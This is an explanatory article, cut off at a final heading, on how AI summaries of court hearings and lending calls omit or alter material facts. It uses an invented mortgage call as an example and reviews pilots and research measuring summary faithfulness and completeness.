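# Why faithful summaries of legal and lending conversations matter: omitted and altered facts in court and loan records

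## How does a conversation become part of a court or loan record?

Automatic speech summarization uses software to turn a court hearing, an official interview or a telephone call into a short written account. Courts and lenders have begun to use it where judges, clerks or call agents used to take notes by hand. In most systems, a speech recognizer turns the sound into text, and a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to generate text, condenses it into a paragraph or a list. The summary goes into a file, and people who never heard the conversation rely on it to decide a case, set a payment plan or answer a complaint.

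The *source conversation* is the hearing, interview or call, as preserved in audio or a verbatim transcript. The *record* is the document or file that later decision makers treat as the account of what people said. Clerks and bank staff have always written short records of long conversations and made mistakes in some of them. When a summary is generated automatically, the only person to ask about a doubtful line may be someone who approved it but didn't write it.

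### One borrower's call

An invented call supplies examples of what can go wrong. Ms Hall rings the company that handles her mortgage. She tells the agent that she has paid February's instalment, but that she lost her job last week and cannot pay March's in full. The agent suggests £215 on 15 March, and she accepts. He also promises to waive the late fee for March. Her dog barks throughout. The software then adds this note to her account:

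> Customer has not paid February. Lost her job. Cannot pay March in full. Customer offered £250 on 15 March.

The missing promise about the late fee is an *omission*, a fact present in the source conversation but absent from the summary. The £250 is an *alteration*, a fact that the summary changes, for example by giving the wrong amount, date or speaker. "Has not paid" is an *inversion*, an alteration that reverses the meaning. "Customer offered" is a *misattribution* because it attributes the agent's suggestion to Ms Hall. A *material fact* is one whose loss or change could alter a decision, a duty or a sum owed. The missing dog is not material, but the waived fee is, because the company will charge Ms Hall if the summary leaves the waiver out.

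*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source conversation supports what a summary says. Here, the call supports two of the summary's four statements. *Completeness* is the share of the important facts that the summary keeps. The call contained five (February paid, job lost, March short, £215 on the 15th, fee waived), and the summary kept two intact. A summary that said only "Customer rang about her mortgage" would be completely faithful but would leave out all five.

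Completeness is harder to measure, because somebody must first decide which facts are important. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, use a language model for this. It extracts self-contained facts from a transcript, each with the page and line numbers that support it. An *LLM judge*, a language model that checks another model's output for errors, then marks each fact as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing. If the first model leaves a fact off the list, the judge won't check whether the summary includes it. The prototype also checks whether the transcript supports the details in the summary, because an unsupported detail lowers faithfulness just as a wrong amount does. In one example, a summary valued a "life insurance policy" at $10 million, but the testimony supported the amount without specifying life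 insurance.

Neither measure depends on whether a statement is true. Suppose Ms Hall is mistaken and her bank rejected the February payment. "Customer states that she paid February" is still a faithful summary, because she did state it. "February paid" is not, because it makes her claim look like an entry from the lender's own ledger. This distinction matters a great deal in court. A judge weighs a party's claim that she repaid a loan against the other evidence, but a court's finding that she repaid it settles the point between the parties unless an appeal overturns it. A summary that presents a claim as a finding has therefore altered the fact, even if every word in it came from the hearing.

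### From sound to file

The record begins with audio. If the microphone is too far from the witness, or two people talk at once, words are lost that no later step can reliably restore. But magistrates' courts, which deal with most criminal cases in England and Wales, still made no recordings in March 2026, according to a parliamentary debate on Westminster Brief. The minister Sarah Sackman (2025) had promised them audio equipment three months earlier in *Trials*, a written answer to Parliament. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson told a June 2026 debate, also on Westminster Brief, that Charlotte Meijer will never have a transcript of her case because the magistrates' court that heard it made no recording.

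Next, the recognizer converts the sound into its best guess at the words. A wrong guess is often another ordinary word, such as "fifty" for "fifteen" or "can" for "can't". Ms Hall's "two-fifteen" could become "two-fifty". The recognizer may have computed a low confidence score for that word, but a plain transcript does not normally include these scores, so the line looks as reliable as the lines around it.

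Software must also work out who spoke, either during speech recognition or as a separate step. In Police Professional's *AI to be used to produce court transcripts*, Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactics, said that overlapping dialogue and multiple speakers make courtrooms difficult. Labelling the wrong speaker is especially damaging in court, where lawyers often put versions of events to witnesses. If a barrister suggests "He was at the house that night" and the transcript attributes the sentence to the witness, the suggestion is recorded as the witness's evidence. Readers can't detect the mistake from the wording, because either person could have said it.

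The language model then usually works from the labelled text, without the sound. It starts with every earlier mistake and can add its own by dropping facts, changing them or supplying details that nobody mentioned. It may also turn a garbled passage into a clear, confident sentence, so the reader can no longer see that something went wrong there.

A person is then supposed to approve the summary. Someone who took part in the call can compare it with memory, and may well notice the incorrect "has not paid". The missing fee waiver is harder to notice because nothing in the summary points to it. Someone who wasn't on the call has to check the summary against the transcript, which Farzi and colleagues describe as exhaustive cross-checking that lawyers currently do without help from software. This check reveals only the language model's errors. If the speech recognizer got the amount wrong, the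 same wrong amount appears in both the transcript and the summary, and the reviewer has to listen to the audio to find the error.

How much we can rely on a signature therefore depends on what the signer knows. *Canadian Lawyer survey* (Mach, 2026) reports that Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal ran a pilot from November 2024 to March 2025 in which it published AI summaries of its cases only after the judge who had chaired the panel, and so knew the case, approved each one. A call agent with another customer waiting may remember the last call well enough, but has far less time to check the summary.

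Once filed, the summary has a date, a reference number and the status of an official entry. Staff copy it into letters and other systems. The audio may be stored elsewhere, under a different retention period, or may no longer exist. Someone who reads the summary later, perhaps after a year, sees a short, fluent paragraph and usually has no reason to doubt it. Each step relies on the output of the previous one, and unless somebody goes back to the recording, nobody has checked the result against the conversation.

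### What courts keep, and who reads it

A *verbatim transcript* records every word. Appeal judges read it because they did not hear the witnesses. Where no proper record exists, an appeal court may have to rely on "the appellant's recollection", according to a white paper from the NCRA, the American court reporters' association. The association's members compete with the software, but its point about appeals is still sound. Many other people don't read transcripts because of the cost. Victims of crime in England and Wales have had to pay hundreds or thousands of pounds for one, according to the Law Gazette.

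*Summary minutes* are shorter than transcripts, and in some countries they are the official record. In German civil courts, for example, the judge commonly dictates a condensed version of what a witness said, and an appeal court then reads these minutes. Anything they omit may be lost permanently, because there may be no fuller text, such as a transcript, from which it could be restored.

A judge's *fact-finding paragraph* is the part of a judgment that sets out which account the court accepts. Appeal judges, and anyone who later enforces the judgment, read it in place of the testimony. The judge writes it from notes, sometimes weeks after the hearing, so an error in an automatic hearing note can become a finding. Quebec's courts issued guidelines in September 2026 that forbid judges to delegate any part of a decision to generative AI but, as Mach reports, permit "a strictly descriptive summary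 of a testimony". It is not obvious that a summary can be strictly descriptive, because leaving out part of what a witness said treats that part as unimportant, and the parties often disagree about what is important.

*Deposition summaries* are used mostly in American civil litigation. Before trial, lawyers question witnesses under oath, and the transcripts often run to hundreds of pages; the nine in the dataset that Farzi and colleagues used averaged about 3,760 lines. Lawyers use the summary to assess a case early, and it can influence whether they settle and whom they question next, well before any judge sees the testimony.

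### What lenders keep, and who reads it

Loan records grow over years, and several of the people who read them work for companies that had no part in the original conversation. The *servicer*, the company that collects payments and deals with the borrower, may not be the lender and can change during the life of the loan.

| Document | What goes into it | Who reads it instead of the source |
|---|---|---|
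| Application notes | What the applicant said about income, work, debts and the purpose of the loan | The underwriter who approves or refuses the loan; later, auditors |
| Call notes | The reason for a call, what the agent did or promised, next steps | The next agent; staff who handle complaints |
| Servicing file | Payment history, letters, call notes and agreed changes to the loan | A new servicer; regulators' examiners; a court in a dispute |
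| Collections notes | Missed payments, promises to pay, disputes, reasons for hardship | Debt collectors; companies that buy the debt; the lender's lawyers |

The law requires lenders and servicers to keep some of this material. Much of the rest exists because whoever takes the next call needs it.

Small remarks can matter later in ways nobody foresees during the call, so a summarizer has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which details will be material. When the American mortgage lender Rocket Companies (2024) announced its call-analysis tool, Rocket Logic – Synopsis, it gave the example of a client who mentions working an overnight shift. The tool would store the remark and later advise staff against calling in the morning. If the summary left out "overnight", staff might only annoy the client by calling at a bad time. But the same remark could also bear on her income or explain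 why she missed three calls about her arrears, and then it would be material.

Transcription also creates evidence that did not exist before. Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, told Mortgage Professional America that brokers with no duty to save every communication now hold transcripts of every call (*Your AI transcripts are now fair game for examiners, attorney warns*). He expects examiners to ask for the transcripts and run them through their own AI. Idziak was warning brokers, but the transcripts could also help borrowers, because someone could use a surviving transcript, or better still the audio behind it, to show that a call note is wrong.

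### Courts are testing, lenders are already doing it

HMCTS (2026), the service that runs the courts of England and Wales, listed transcription support and case summarisation in April 2026 among the uses of AI it was exploring. *Justice Transcribe in Courts*, by the Ministry of Justice's Justice AI Unit, describes pilots in which HMCTS's tool, Justice Transcribe, already turns hearings into summaries and structured case notes, replacing manual note-taking. It gives early results from the tribunal chamber that hears immigration and asylum appeals. The Home Office has a separate tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who first decide claims. In April 2026 the ministry also announced a test of Justice Transcribe's accuracy in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes.

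An MP asked how the government would identify, challenge and correct errors in AI transcripts of criminal proceedings. Sackman (2026), in *Criminal Proceedings*, replied in January that HMCTS was piloting automated transcription for possible use across all courts and tribunals. In another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, the government promised "robust processes" for handling errors before any wider use. Such a promise requires *assurance*, which is the evidence and argument offered to show that a system is fit for a stated use, before and during that use.

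Canadian courts are cautious about AI, and their approaches differ. British Columbia's Court of Appeal told Mach in 2026 that it was evaluating generative AI for transcription and summarization. Quebec's Court of Appeal let several justices try AI legal software for some weeks, then barred judges, clerks and other staff from using it because the experiment raised numerous concerns.

Lenders are much further along in using AI to summarize conversations. In February 2026 Barclays said that its American consumer bank, which issues credit cards and instalment loans, had used generative AI to summarize more than eight million customer calls since October 2025. The summaries record the reason for the call, the actions taken and the next steps, and agents read them when the customer calls again. In Britain, NatWest's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow’s banking through technology* (2026) reports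 that automated call summaries and simpler complaint responses together saved its retail bank more than 70,000 hours. Rocket Companies' *AI-powered servicing earns Rocket Mortgage top marks in overall satisfaction* reports that its tool now supports more than 3.4 million mortgage-servicing calls a year.

Barclays adds that its agents, rather than the technology, make the decisions about customers' accounts. But the bank also promotes the summaries as a way for agents to make quick, informed decisions, so a wrong summary can still lead to a wrong decision. Neither Barclays nor NatWest gives an error rate alongside its figures. There is little public evidence of AI mistakes in loan files, but that would probably be true even if mistakes were common, because borrowers rarely see the notes on their own accounts.

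## Which facts do automated summaries drop or change, and how often?

Because courts and lenders publish so little, nearly all the available figures on errors come from researchers who tested summarizers on other kinds of conversation, such as chat messages, customer-service exchanges, meetings and medical consultations. The kinds of error they describe could all occur in a loan file or a hearing note, but their error rates are a less reliable guide to how often that would happen.

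### Seven kinds of error

The note on Ms Hall's account left out a promise, got a payment backwards, and recorded a wrong amount and a wrong speaker. A summary can also remove a speaker's doubt, present one side's claim as agreed by both sides, or add something that nobody mentioned. These examples are fictional.

| Error | In the source conversation | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | A tenant owes rent, and says the landlord agreed to wait for it | Tenant owes rent |
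| Inversion | "I never signed the guarantee" | Witness signed the guarantee |
| Misattribution | The lender's barrister suggests that the borrower read the terms | Borrower said she had read the terms |
| Wrong amount or date | "I'll pay £1,500 by the 13th" | Customer will pay £1,500 by the 30th |
| Hedge turned into a certainty | "I might manage something on Friday" | Customer will pay on Friday |
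| Disputed claim reported as agreed | The lender says it sent a default notice; the borrower denies that it arrived | Borrower received a default notice |
| Invented detail | A borrower asks for lower payments and gives no reason | Customer asked for lower payments because of illness |

An invented detail replaces nothing, so it is neither an omission nor an alteration.

Researchers at first sorted such errors mostly by grammar. *CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021) lists eight types, including negation errors, which can reverse the meaning, and modality errors, which mishandle words such as "may" or "could". In the paper's example, "School may be cancelled today" becomes "School is cancelled today". That change is harmless in a family chat, but changing "may pay" to "will pay" in a collections note records a possible payment as a definite one.

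*Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (Zhu, Qi and Lau, 2023) introduced DiaSumFact, a dataset built from 475 machine-written summaries of chats and meetings. Annotators checked 1,340 sentences and sorted the errors into six classes. An entity error is a wrong person or thing, a predicate error is a wrong action, and a circumstance error is a wrong detail such as the time or place. In a coreference error, a pronoun refers to the wrong person or to nobody. A link error misstates how two facts are related, and the sixth class covers all other errors. Errors appeared in 33.3% of the sentences about chats and 41.9% of those about meetings. The models are obsolete, so the rates don't describe current systems, but the classes are still useful.

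Link errors, which connect true facts falsely, are easy to underrate. Suppose Ms Hall had also missed a payment in the autumn, months before she lost her job. If a note said she missed that payment because she lost her job, a later reader who checked the dates might conclude that she had lied.

Zhu and colleagues also distinguished between errors that reuse words from the conversation and errors that use words nobody said. If a summary wrongly says "£250" and nobody mentioned that figure, a reviewer who searches the transcript will spot the mistake at once. But if the agent had earlier mentioned £250 as the normal instalment, the reviewer would find the figure and think the summary was correct.

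The grammatical classes don't reflect how much an error matters legally, however. A wrong speaker and a wrong name for a television programme could both be entity errors. A more recent scheme, *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), by Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues at the University of Southern California and the American bank Capital One, comes closer to what a court or lender needs. Its ten error types include speaker misattribution, changed meaning and viewpoint distortion, in which a summary presents something a speaker said as fact. The researchers found viewpoint distortion in 20.8% of 192 summaries. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake but a problem when a client is talking to a bank's agent.

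Summaries seem to reverse facts outright less often. *TofuEval* (2024), a test of dialogue summaries, defined a category for sentences that fully contradict the source, through a wrong "not" or an opposite word, but dropped it after finding no examples. But Barclays has summarized more than eight million calls, so a reversal in one of every 10,000 summaries would put 800 reversed facts into its customers' files. Models may also fail to recognize a reversal. In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test on Korean court material, one model accepted a summary saying the Supreme Court had upheld a lower court's reasoning about a mortgage contract, when the Supreme Court had rejected that reasoning and sent the case back.

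Invented details often come from reasonable guesses. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, found that such guesses made up roughly 38% of the errors in summaries by two large language models. In one conversation, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary describes Peyton as a daughter. Peyton could as easily be a wife, which would matter to a lender counting a borrower's dependants. Misattribution accounted for 58% of the errors about who was who in the language models' summaries, compared with 5% in those of an older summarizer.

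Sometimes a model invents a fact because it was asked for one. *FECT* (2025), a study of contact-centre transcripts, describes a conversation that consisted only of a voicemail. When the researchers asked a model what the customer had called about, its answer was "the management system". A note template with a compulsory "reason for call" box requires a model to answer the same question for every recording, including those that don't contain the answer.

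### Why conversation causes these errors

A written report usually states a fact in one place, but in conversation the fact is often split between two speakers. A barrister asks, "You received the letter on 3 May?" and the witness says, "Yes." The question isn't evidence, and "yes" means nothing without it, so the summarizer has to combine the two. Negative questions are harder to summarize. If the barrister asks, "You never received the letter?" then "yes" could mean that the witness did receive it or that they didn't. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) links negation errors to this kind of dialogue, in which speakers contradict each other or leave an event unconfirmed.

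People also refuse without saying no. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, Lilly offers to pay for an evening out and Marshall answers that he wouldn't let a woman pay for him. He is turning her down, but a faulty summary records that he accepted. Similarly, a borrower who answers a proposed repayment plan with "I've got three children to feed" has not agreed to it.

When a speaker says "Two-fifty, no, sorry, two-fifteen," the transcript contains both amounts, but a payment note needs only the second. In testimony, the first may matter too, because the other side can question a witness about changing her answer. A summary that keeps only the corrected answer is faithful but omits the change, which may be the most important part of the testimony.

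The word "I" refers to a different person each time the speaker changes, so the summarizer must turn every "I" and "you" into a name or a role. A single wrong speaker label can make several facts wrong. Tang and colleagues attributed some wrong references to models that could not tell which participant was speaking.

Some of a conversation's meaning may depend on earlier conversations. Min and Song (2026), in *Don't Scroll Back*, studied summaries of recent stretches of long-running dialogues and found that a stretch seldom makes sense by itself. It contains pronouns whose referents appeared earlier, people and things whose details the speakers already know, and decisions whose reasons came up days before. Such references are common in loan servicing. If a borrower asks for the "same arrangement as last time," the agent may remember the last call, but the phrase is almost useless to a summarizer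 that receives only today's.

### What counts as an omission?

In *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2022) tracked omissions by utterance, or single turn of speech. Their software first identified the utterances that a human-written reference summary drew on. It then marked an utterance as omitted if the machine's summary left out any content the reference had taken from it. In one dialogue, Karen says she will ask a friend who is a psychologist for advice. The machine's summary kept "friend" but dropped "psychologist", so the software marked her utterance as omitted.

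By this definition, at least 70% of the summaries omitted something, rising to nearly 90% for customer service and meetings. The missing utterances came from all parts of the dialogues. Ramnath and colleagues, using human annotators and a newer model, found that summaries most often missed turns from the middle. Under either finding, a reviewer who checks only the beginning and end of a call could miss omissions.

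Labelling utterances helps reviewers by directing them to a particular line of the transcript, but it relies on a human-written reference summary. If that summary also left out Ms Hall's fee waiver, the software would not detect the omission. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked the human-written references in 13 collections of conversations, including four of the five that Zou and colleagues had used. On average, the references contained only 39.1% of the key facts, and in customer service only 32.3%. The earlier omission rates, though high, may therefore be too low.

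The research closest to court testimony has the same weakness. In *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues*, Bhardwaj, Arora and Akhtar (2026) collected summaries of 376 witness interviews about crimes. They scored models largely on how closely their output resembled human-written summaries, which does not measure how often facts are lost or changed. In the example they print, a witness describes a delivery boy who receives a message asking for help, goes back into the house, finds a man dead in a bathtub and hears a woman threaten to kill him. The human-written summary of events stops at the message, so a model compared with it would gain nothing by mentioning the body. The printed summary may be abridged, since it is much shorter than the collection's average of about 150 words for event summaries.

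### Twenty-eight models and 1,800 conversations

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring summaries against the conversations themselves. Their test, OmniCSEval, contains 300 English conversations from each of six settings: daily life, media interviews, screenplays, customer service, healthcare and meetings. They gave all 1,800 conversations to each of 28 language models with the instruction "Summarize the above conversation", which produced 50,400 summaries.

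To measure completeness, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that was not among the 28, list the key facts in each conversation and then review its list. The facts it kept went straight into the answer key. The researchers reviewed the facts it removed and restored those they unanimously considered key. A different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then searched each summary for each key fact. The completeness score was the share of key facts it found.

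To measure faithfulness, DeepSeek-V3.2 split each summary into the smallest statements it could, so that "Customer offered £250 on 15 March" might become an offer, an amount and a date. It then checked each statement against the conversation. The faithfulness score was the share of statements that passed.

The answer key still depends on judgement. In customer service, the researchers restored 289 of the facts that Gemini had removed as unimportant, about a tenth of the final list. People also disagreed with one another, and their agreement was lower in customer service than in the other five settings. Cohen's kappa there was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a problem for lenders, whose calls resemble customer service more than any other setting in the test.

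The table gives scores, in per cent, for seven of the models. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

| Model | Reasoning | Customer service: complete | Customer service: faithful | Meetings: complete | Meetings: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 91.1 | 95.8 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4o | No | 80.2 | 96.1 | 36.5 | 97.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 88.3 | 95.6 | 53.9 | 97.0 |
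| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 82.5 | 96.3 | 34.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Yes | 84.1 | 93.3 | 55.0 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | No | 76.4 | 95.7 | 41.9 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | No | 64.1 | 92.6 | 20.9 | 96.6 |

Reasoning made summaries more complete, especially for long conversations, but not more faithful. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one with reasoning and one without, allow a fairly clean comparison. Over all six settings, the reasoning version kept 68.9% of the key facts, compared with 59.8% for the other version, but its faithfulness was lower, at 93.9% compared with 95.3%. GPT-5 was the most complete model in the test, but it was not more faithful than GPT-4o by a statistically significant margin. A likely explanation is that reasoning helps a model decide what matters, but copying an amount correctly takes little reasoning, and each extra step is another chance to infer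 something that nobody said.

The results for meetings are probably the better guide for courts. The meetings had eight speakers on average and were about 10,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). Their summaries were highly faithful but often badly incomplete. GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, scored 96.6% for faithfulness but omitted almost four-fifths of the key facts. A supplier could truthfully advertise the faithfulness score to a court without mentioning the omissions.

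### From rates per fact to errors per call

The customer-service conversations in the test have 9.9 key facts on average. GPT-5 missed 8.9% of them, or roughly one per conversation. The meetings average 19.5 key facts, and GPT-5 missed nearly four per meeting.

Faithfulness of 95.8% sounds comfortable until one counts the statements. Across all models and settings, a summary contained about 22. Take a customer-service summary with 20 statements, and suppose that each has a 95.8% chance of being supported and that errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 20 are supported is then 0.958 multiplied by itself 20 times:

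0.958²⁰ ≈ 0.42

So about 42% of the summaries would contain no unsupported statements. On the same assumption, about 39% (0.911¹⁰) would keep all ten key facts. Only about one summary in six would do both.

Errors are probably not independent, though, because a garbled recording or a swapped speaker label can cause several in one summary and none in the next. If 95.8% of statements are correct, a summary of 20 statements contains 0.84 errors on average. If errors always came in threes, 72% of summaries would be error-free. With the same average, the error-free share could be as low as 16%, if every faulty summary has exactly one error, or as high as 95.8%, if the faulty summaries have every statement wrong.

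Direct counts don't settle the matter. Ramnath and colleagues found at least one hallucination, a statement that the source does not support, in 70.3% of their summaries, not counting viewpoint distortion. Ferracane and colleagues found inconsistencies in about 23% of GPT-4's summaries of short everyday dialogues. So about 30% of summaries were free of the errors counted in the first study and 77% in the second, but the studies used different models, conversations and annotators. The 42% falls between these figures, but it is an illustration of how small rates accumulate, not a measured rate. If errors cluster, a reviewer who finds one in a summary should look harder for a second.

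### How far do these figures apply to courts and lenders?

None of the 1,800 conversations comes from a court or a lender. Half of the customer-service set is exchanges with companies on Twitter, and the other half is enquiries and bookings for trains, hotels, restaurants and the like. The conversations in this set average 266 tokens, perhaps 200 words, which two people could say in under two minutes. A call about arrears lasts longer and contains more facts, so an estimate of one lost fact per call may well be too low for lending.

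The one-line instruction probably has the opposite effect, because a lender can tell the model to record every promise, amount and date, which should reduce omissions of those facts. The newest of the 28 models tested dates from November 2025, and their makers have since released better ones. The tested version of GPT-5 came out nine months after that of GPT-4o, and completeness in meetings rose from 36.5% to 80.7%, while faithfulness rose by 0.6 points. If that pattern has continued, current models omit far fewer facts, but it is harder to guess how much less often they alter them.

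The faithfulness scores may miss many cases in which a summary presents a claim as fact. DeepSeek-V3.2, the judge, was instructed to accept a statement if the conversation stated it or if it "can be inferred". Under that rule, "February paid" would probably pass, because Ms Hall did say that she had paid. The judge also makes mistakes. Compared with human labels, its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on supported and on unsupported statements, was 87%. When only about 4% of statements are unsupported, mistakes on that scale could considerably raise or lower the measured rate.

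The models also received text, so the test provides little evidence about how speech recognition errors affect summaries. In *SAUCE*, Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) studied those errors using telephone conversations in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian. They ran the audio through speech recognition and machine translation, had GPT-4o summarize the resulting English, and compared the summaries with accurate translations of the calls. Recognition and translation errors together nearly halved the share of important facts that the summaries included, but faithfulness stayed above 90%.

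The two scores diverged because GPT-4o wrote vague but mostly accurate summaries when its input was poor. English calls that need no translation should have less of this problem. But a court or lender that checks only for false statements would miss it, and it would most affect people who don't speak the language of the record.

### Why did a medical test find so few errors?

Some systems make far fewer errors. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) describes the winning entries in the 2026 Beyond Transcription Challenge, in which teams built systems that turn recordings of doctor-patient conversations directly into clinical notes. An LLM judge found that 0.08% of the claims in notes from Olev and Alumäe's best system were hallucinated and 0.16% contradicted the conversation. Together that is about one claim in 400, compared with one in 24 for GPT-5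 in customer service. If errors were independent, a note with 20 claims would be free of both kinds about 95% of the time.

Part of the difference is probably real, because Olev and Alumäe trained their models for this one task, using 7,200 conversations and a fixed note format, whereas Zhou and colleagues gave general models a one-line instruction. A lender with millions of recorded calls could train a summarizer the same way. But Olev and Alumäe's test conversations were synthetic, with computer-generated voices, and came from the same source as the training conversations. Other leading teams also had hallucination rates below 0.5%, which suggests that the conversations or the judge explain some of the gap.

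The notes were also less complete than their error rates might suggest. Judged by matching medical terms, the winning system recovered only 54% of the concepts in the reference notes. That measure is strict, since it may miss a correct fact stated in different words, and the LLM judge gave the same system 4.5 out of 5 for coverage. The organizers included only three realistic recordings. On those, the winner's overall score for medical concepts rose from 0.563 to 0.607, while the score of another entrant, described in *JYVA at BeTraC* (2026), fell from 0.501 to 0.425. Three recordings are too few to show how well either system would work in a real clinic, let alone in a courtroom.

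The measured error rate depends on what the checker counts as an error, even when the material is identical. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a study by the company Augnito, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) used a model to check clinical notes from 100 consultations. The hallucination rate was 35.2% when the model rejected everything the transcript did not explicitly state, and 9.1% when it accepted synonyms and reasonable medical inferences. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

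The looser standard makes sense in medicine because a doctor's note should include a diagnosis inferred from the symptoms, not just the patient's words. But a court clerk shouldn't infer that a hesitant witness was lying, and a call agent shouldn't infer that a borrower who lost her job can't afford her house. Records of testimony and loan calls need a standard closer to the literal one, with an allowance for synonyms. Rates measured under the medical standard will therefore understate the errors that matter in these records.

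People also apply the same rule differently. In *CARE* (2026), a study of medical summaries, two annotators looked for hallucinations in the same 228 sentences. One flagged twelve and the other six, and they agreed on four. The error rate would be 5.3% by the first annotator's count and 2.6% by the second's.

All these measures give each fact the same weight. A lost booking reference counts as much as a lost promise to waive a fee, so even a very low error rate doesn't measure how much damage a single error can do. A study built around a trial over a private loan examines that damage.

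## How much can one wrong sentence change in a trial over a loan?

When a private lender in China sues for repayment, the judge has to establish how much was lent, when, at what interest rate, and how much the borrower has repaid. The judge records these facts in the fact-finding paragraph of the judgment. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Dialogue Inspectional Summarization with Factual Inconsistency Awareness*, trained software to write that paragraph from the hearing. Their study is useful to both courts and lenders because it deals with court hearings in loan disputes.

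### The hearings and the judges' findings

The researchers collected more than 300,000 records of hearings in private-loan disputes, each with the judgment that followed. Legal experts labelled 45,531 of them. After removing cases whose findings followed a fixed formula, the researchers had 30,481 pairs of hearings and findings. They used 27,432 for training, 1,524 for tuning and 1,525 for testing.

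The labels cover two kinds of information. Twelve "factual aspects" are matters that a judge may have to settle:

- whether the lender sued in time and had asked for repayment
- whether there was a written agreement, whether the loan was a private one, and whether anyone guaranteed it
- whether the parties agreed an interest rate, a repayment period, a loan period and a default clause
- whether the lender handed over the money, whether the borrower repaid any of it, and whether a debt remains

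The fourteen "factual entities" are particulars of the loan: its amount, length, start date and end date; the date and amount of its delivery; the date of repayment; the principal and interest repaid; any penalty; the principal outstanding; and the monthly, annual and overdue interest rates. For each case, the experts marked which aspects the finding should cover and which relevant entities were missing from the hearing. On average, a case needed 5.4 aspects and was missing 2.2 entities.

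Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CDD*, describe what appears to be the same collection, with the same number of cases and the same split, and add that court clerks wrote the transcripts by hand. A transcript averages about 38 turns of speech, which is very few for a trial. Gan and colleagues say that a hearing of one to two hours can contain 10,000 to 30,000 words. Either most of these hearings were very short or the clerks condensed them, and if they did, they may have left out some facts before any software was involved.

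### Training a model to notice gaps

The researchers' model reads each turn together with the speaker's role (judge, plaintiff or defendant), then writes the finding one word at a time. It can copy words from the hearing, which helps with names and amounts. Their main addition was to train it on two other tasks at the same time.

In the aspect task, the model uses its internal representation of its draft to predict which of the 12 aspects the finding should cover. In the missing-entity task, it compares the draft with the hearing to predict which of the 14 entities are needed for the case but missing from the hearing. The software shows these predictions to the judge, who can look for the missing facts in the evidence.

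Training adjusts the model to reduce a single number, the *loss*, which combines its errors on all three tasks:

L = L_summary + λₐ L_aspects + λₘ L_missing

The summary loss measures how well the model predicts the judge's wording. If the judge's finding has T tokens, and P(fₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position t, then

L_summary = −(1/T) Σ log P(fₜ)

The other two losses score yes-or-no predictions. If the correct label is z (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the model's probability of "yes" is p, each prediction adds

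−[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

and the model averages the result over the 12 aspects or 14 entities. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the label and the prediction, evidently by mistake.) Suppose the finding should mention repayment. A model that gives this a probability of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.11, while a model that gives it 0.1 adds 2.30. The weights λₐ and λₘ set how much the extra tasks count. The researchers used 0.5 and 0.35 for their own network, and 0.1 for both when they added the tasks to PEGASUS, a summarization model from Google that had already learned from a large body of text.

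No part of this loss measures whether the sums are right. The aspect task trains the model to identify repayment as important, whatever amount it then writes. The summary loss weights every token equally, so a low probability for the correct debt adds no more to the loss than an equally low probability for the correct comma.

### Readable summaries with the wrong facts

The researchers scored the results with ROUGE, a family of measures that compare a machine's wording with a reference text. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two texts share. Five annotators trained in reading legal documents also rated the summaries of 100 test cases on a scale of 1 to 5. The "basic network" in the table is an older design without the extra tasks, and the "hierarchical network" adds a structure suited to long documents.

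| Text | ROUGE-1 | Logical completeness | Factual consistency | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 42.2 | 2.32 | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Hierarchical network | 45.6 | 3.18 | 2.65 | 4.45 |
| Researchers' network, with both tasks | 49.0 | 3.60 | 3.33 | 4.50 |
| PEGASUS | 55.0 | 3.91 | 3.84 | 4.68 |
| PEGASUS with both tasks | 55.6 | 3.99 | 3.93 | 4.72 |
| Judge's own finding | – | 4.70 | 4.25 | 4.88 |

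The basic network scored 1.22 for factual consistency, close to the lowest possible score. If the annotators gave whole marks, at least 78% of those marks were 1s. Yet the same summaries scored 4.22 for readability, and their ROUGE-1 score was only 3.4 points below that of the hierarchical network, whose factual score was more than twice as high. ROUGE ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did, so it contains some information about quality, but a score of 42 didn't show that the facts were nearly all wrong. Farzi and colleagues also consider ROUGE inadequate for legal summaries, partly because it doesn't measure factual accuracy.

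The extra tasks raised PEGASUS's factual consistency by only 0.09, which could easily be chance in a sample of 100 cases. Most of the improvement over the older networks came from using a better model.

Gan and colleagues attributed 25.5% of their system's errors to confusion between similar facts, such as two dates or two payments. Another 14.6% arose where the model had to reason, for example to add up a total or infer a date. A further 18.1% came from the extra tasks, because a wrong prediction about what the summary should cover can lead the model to write something false. Gan and colleagues do not explain the remaining 41.8%.

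### A debt grows by 72%

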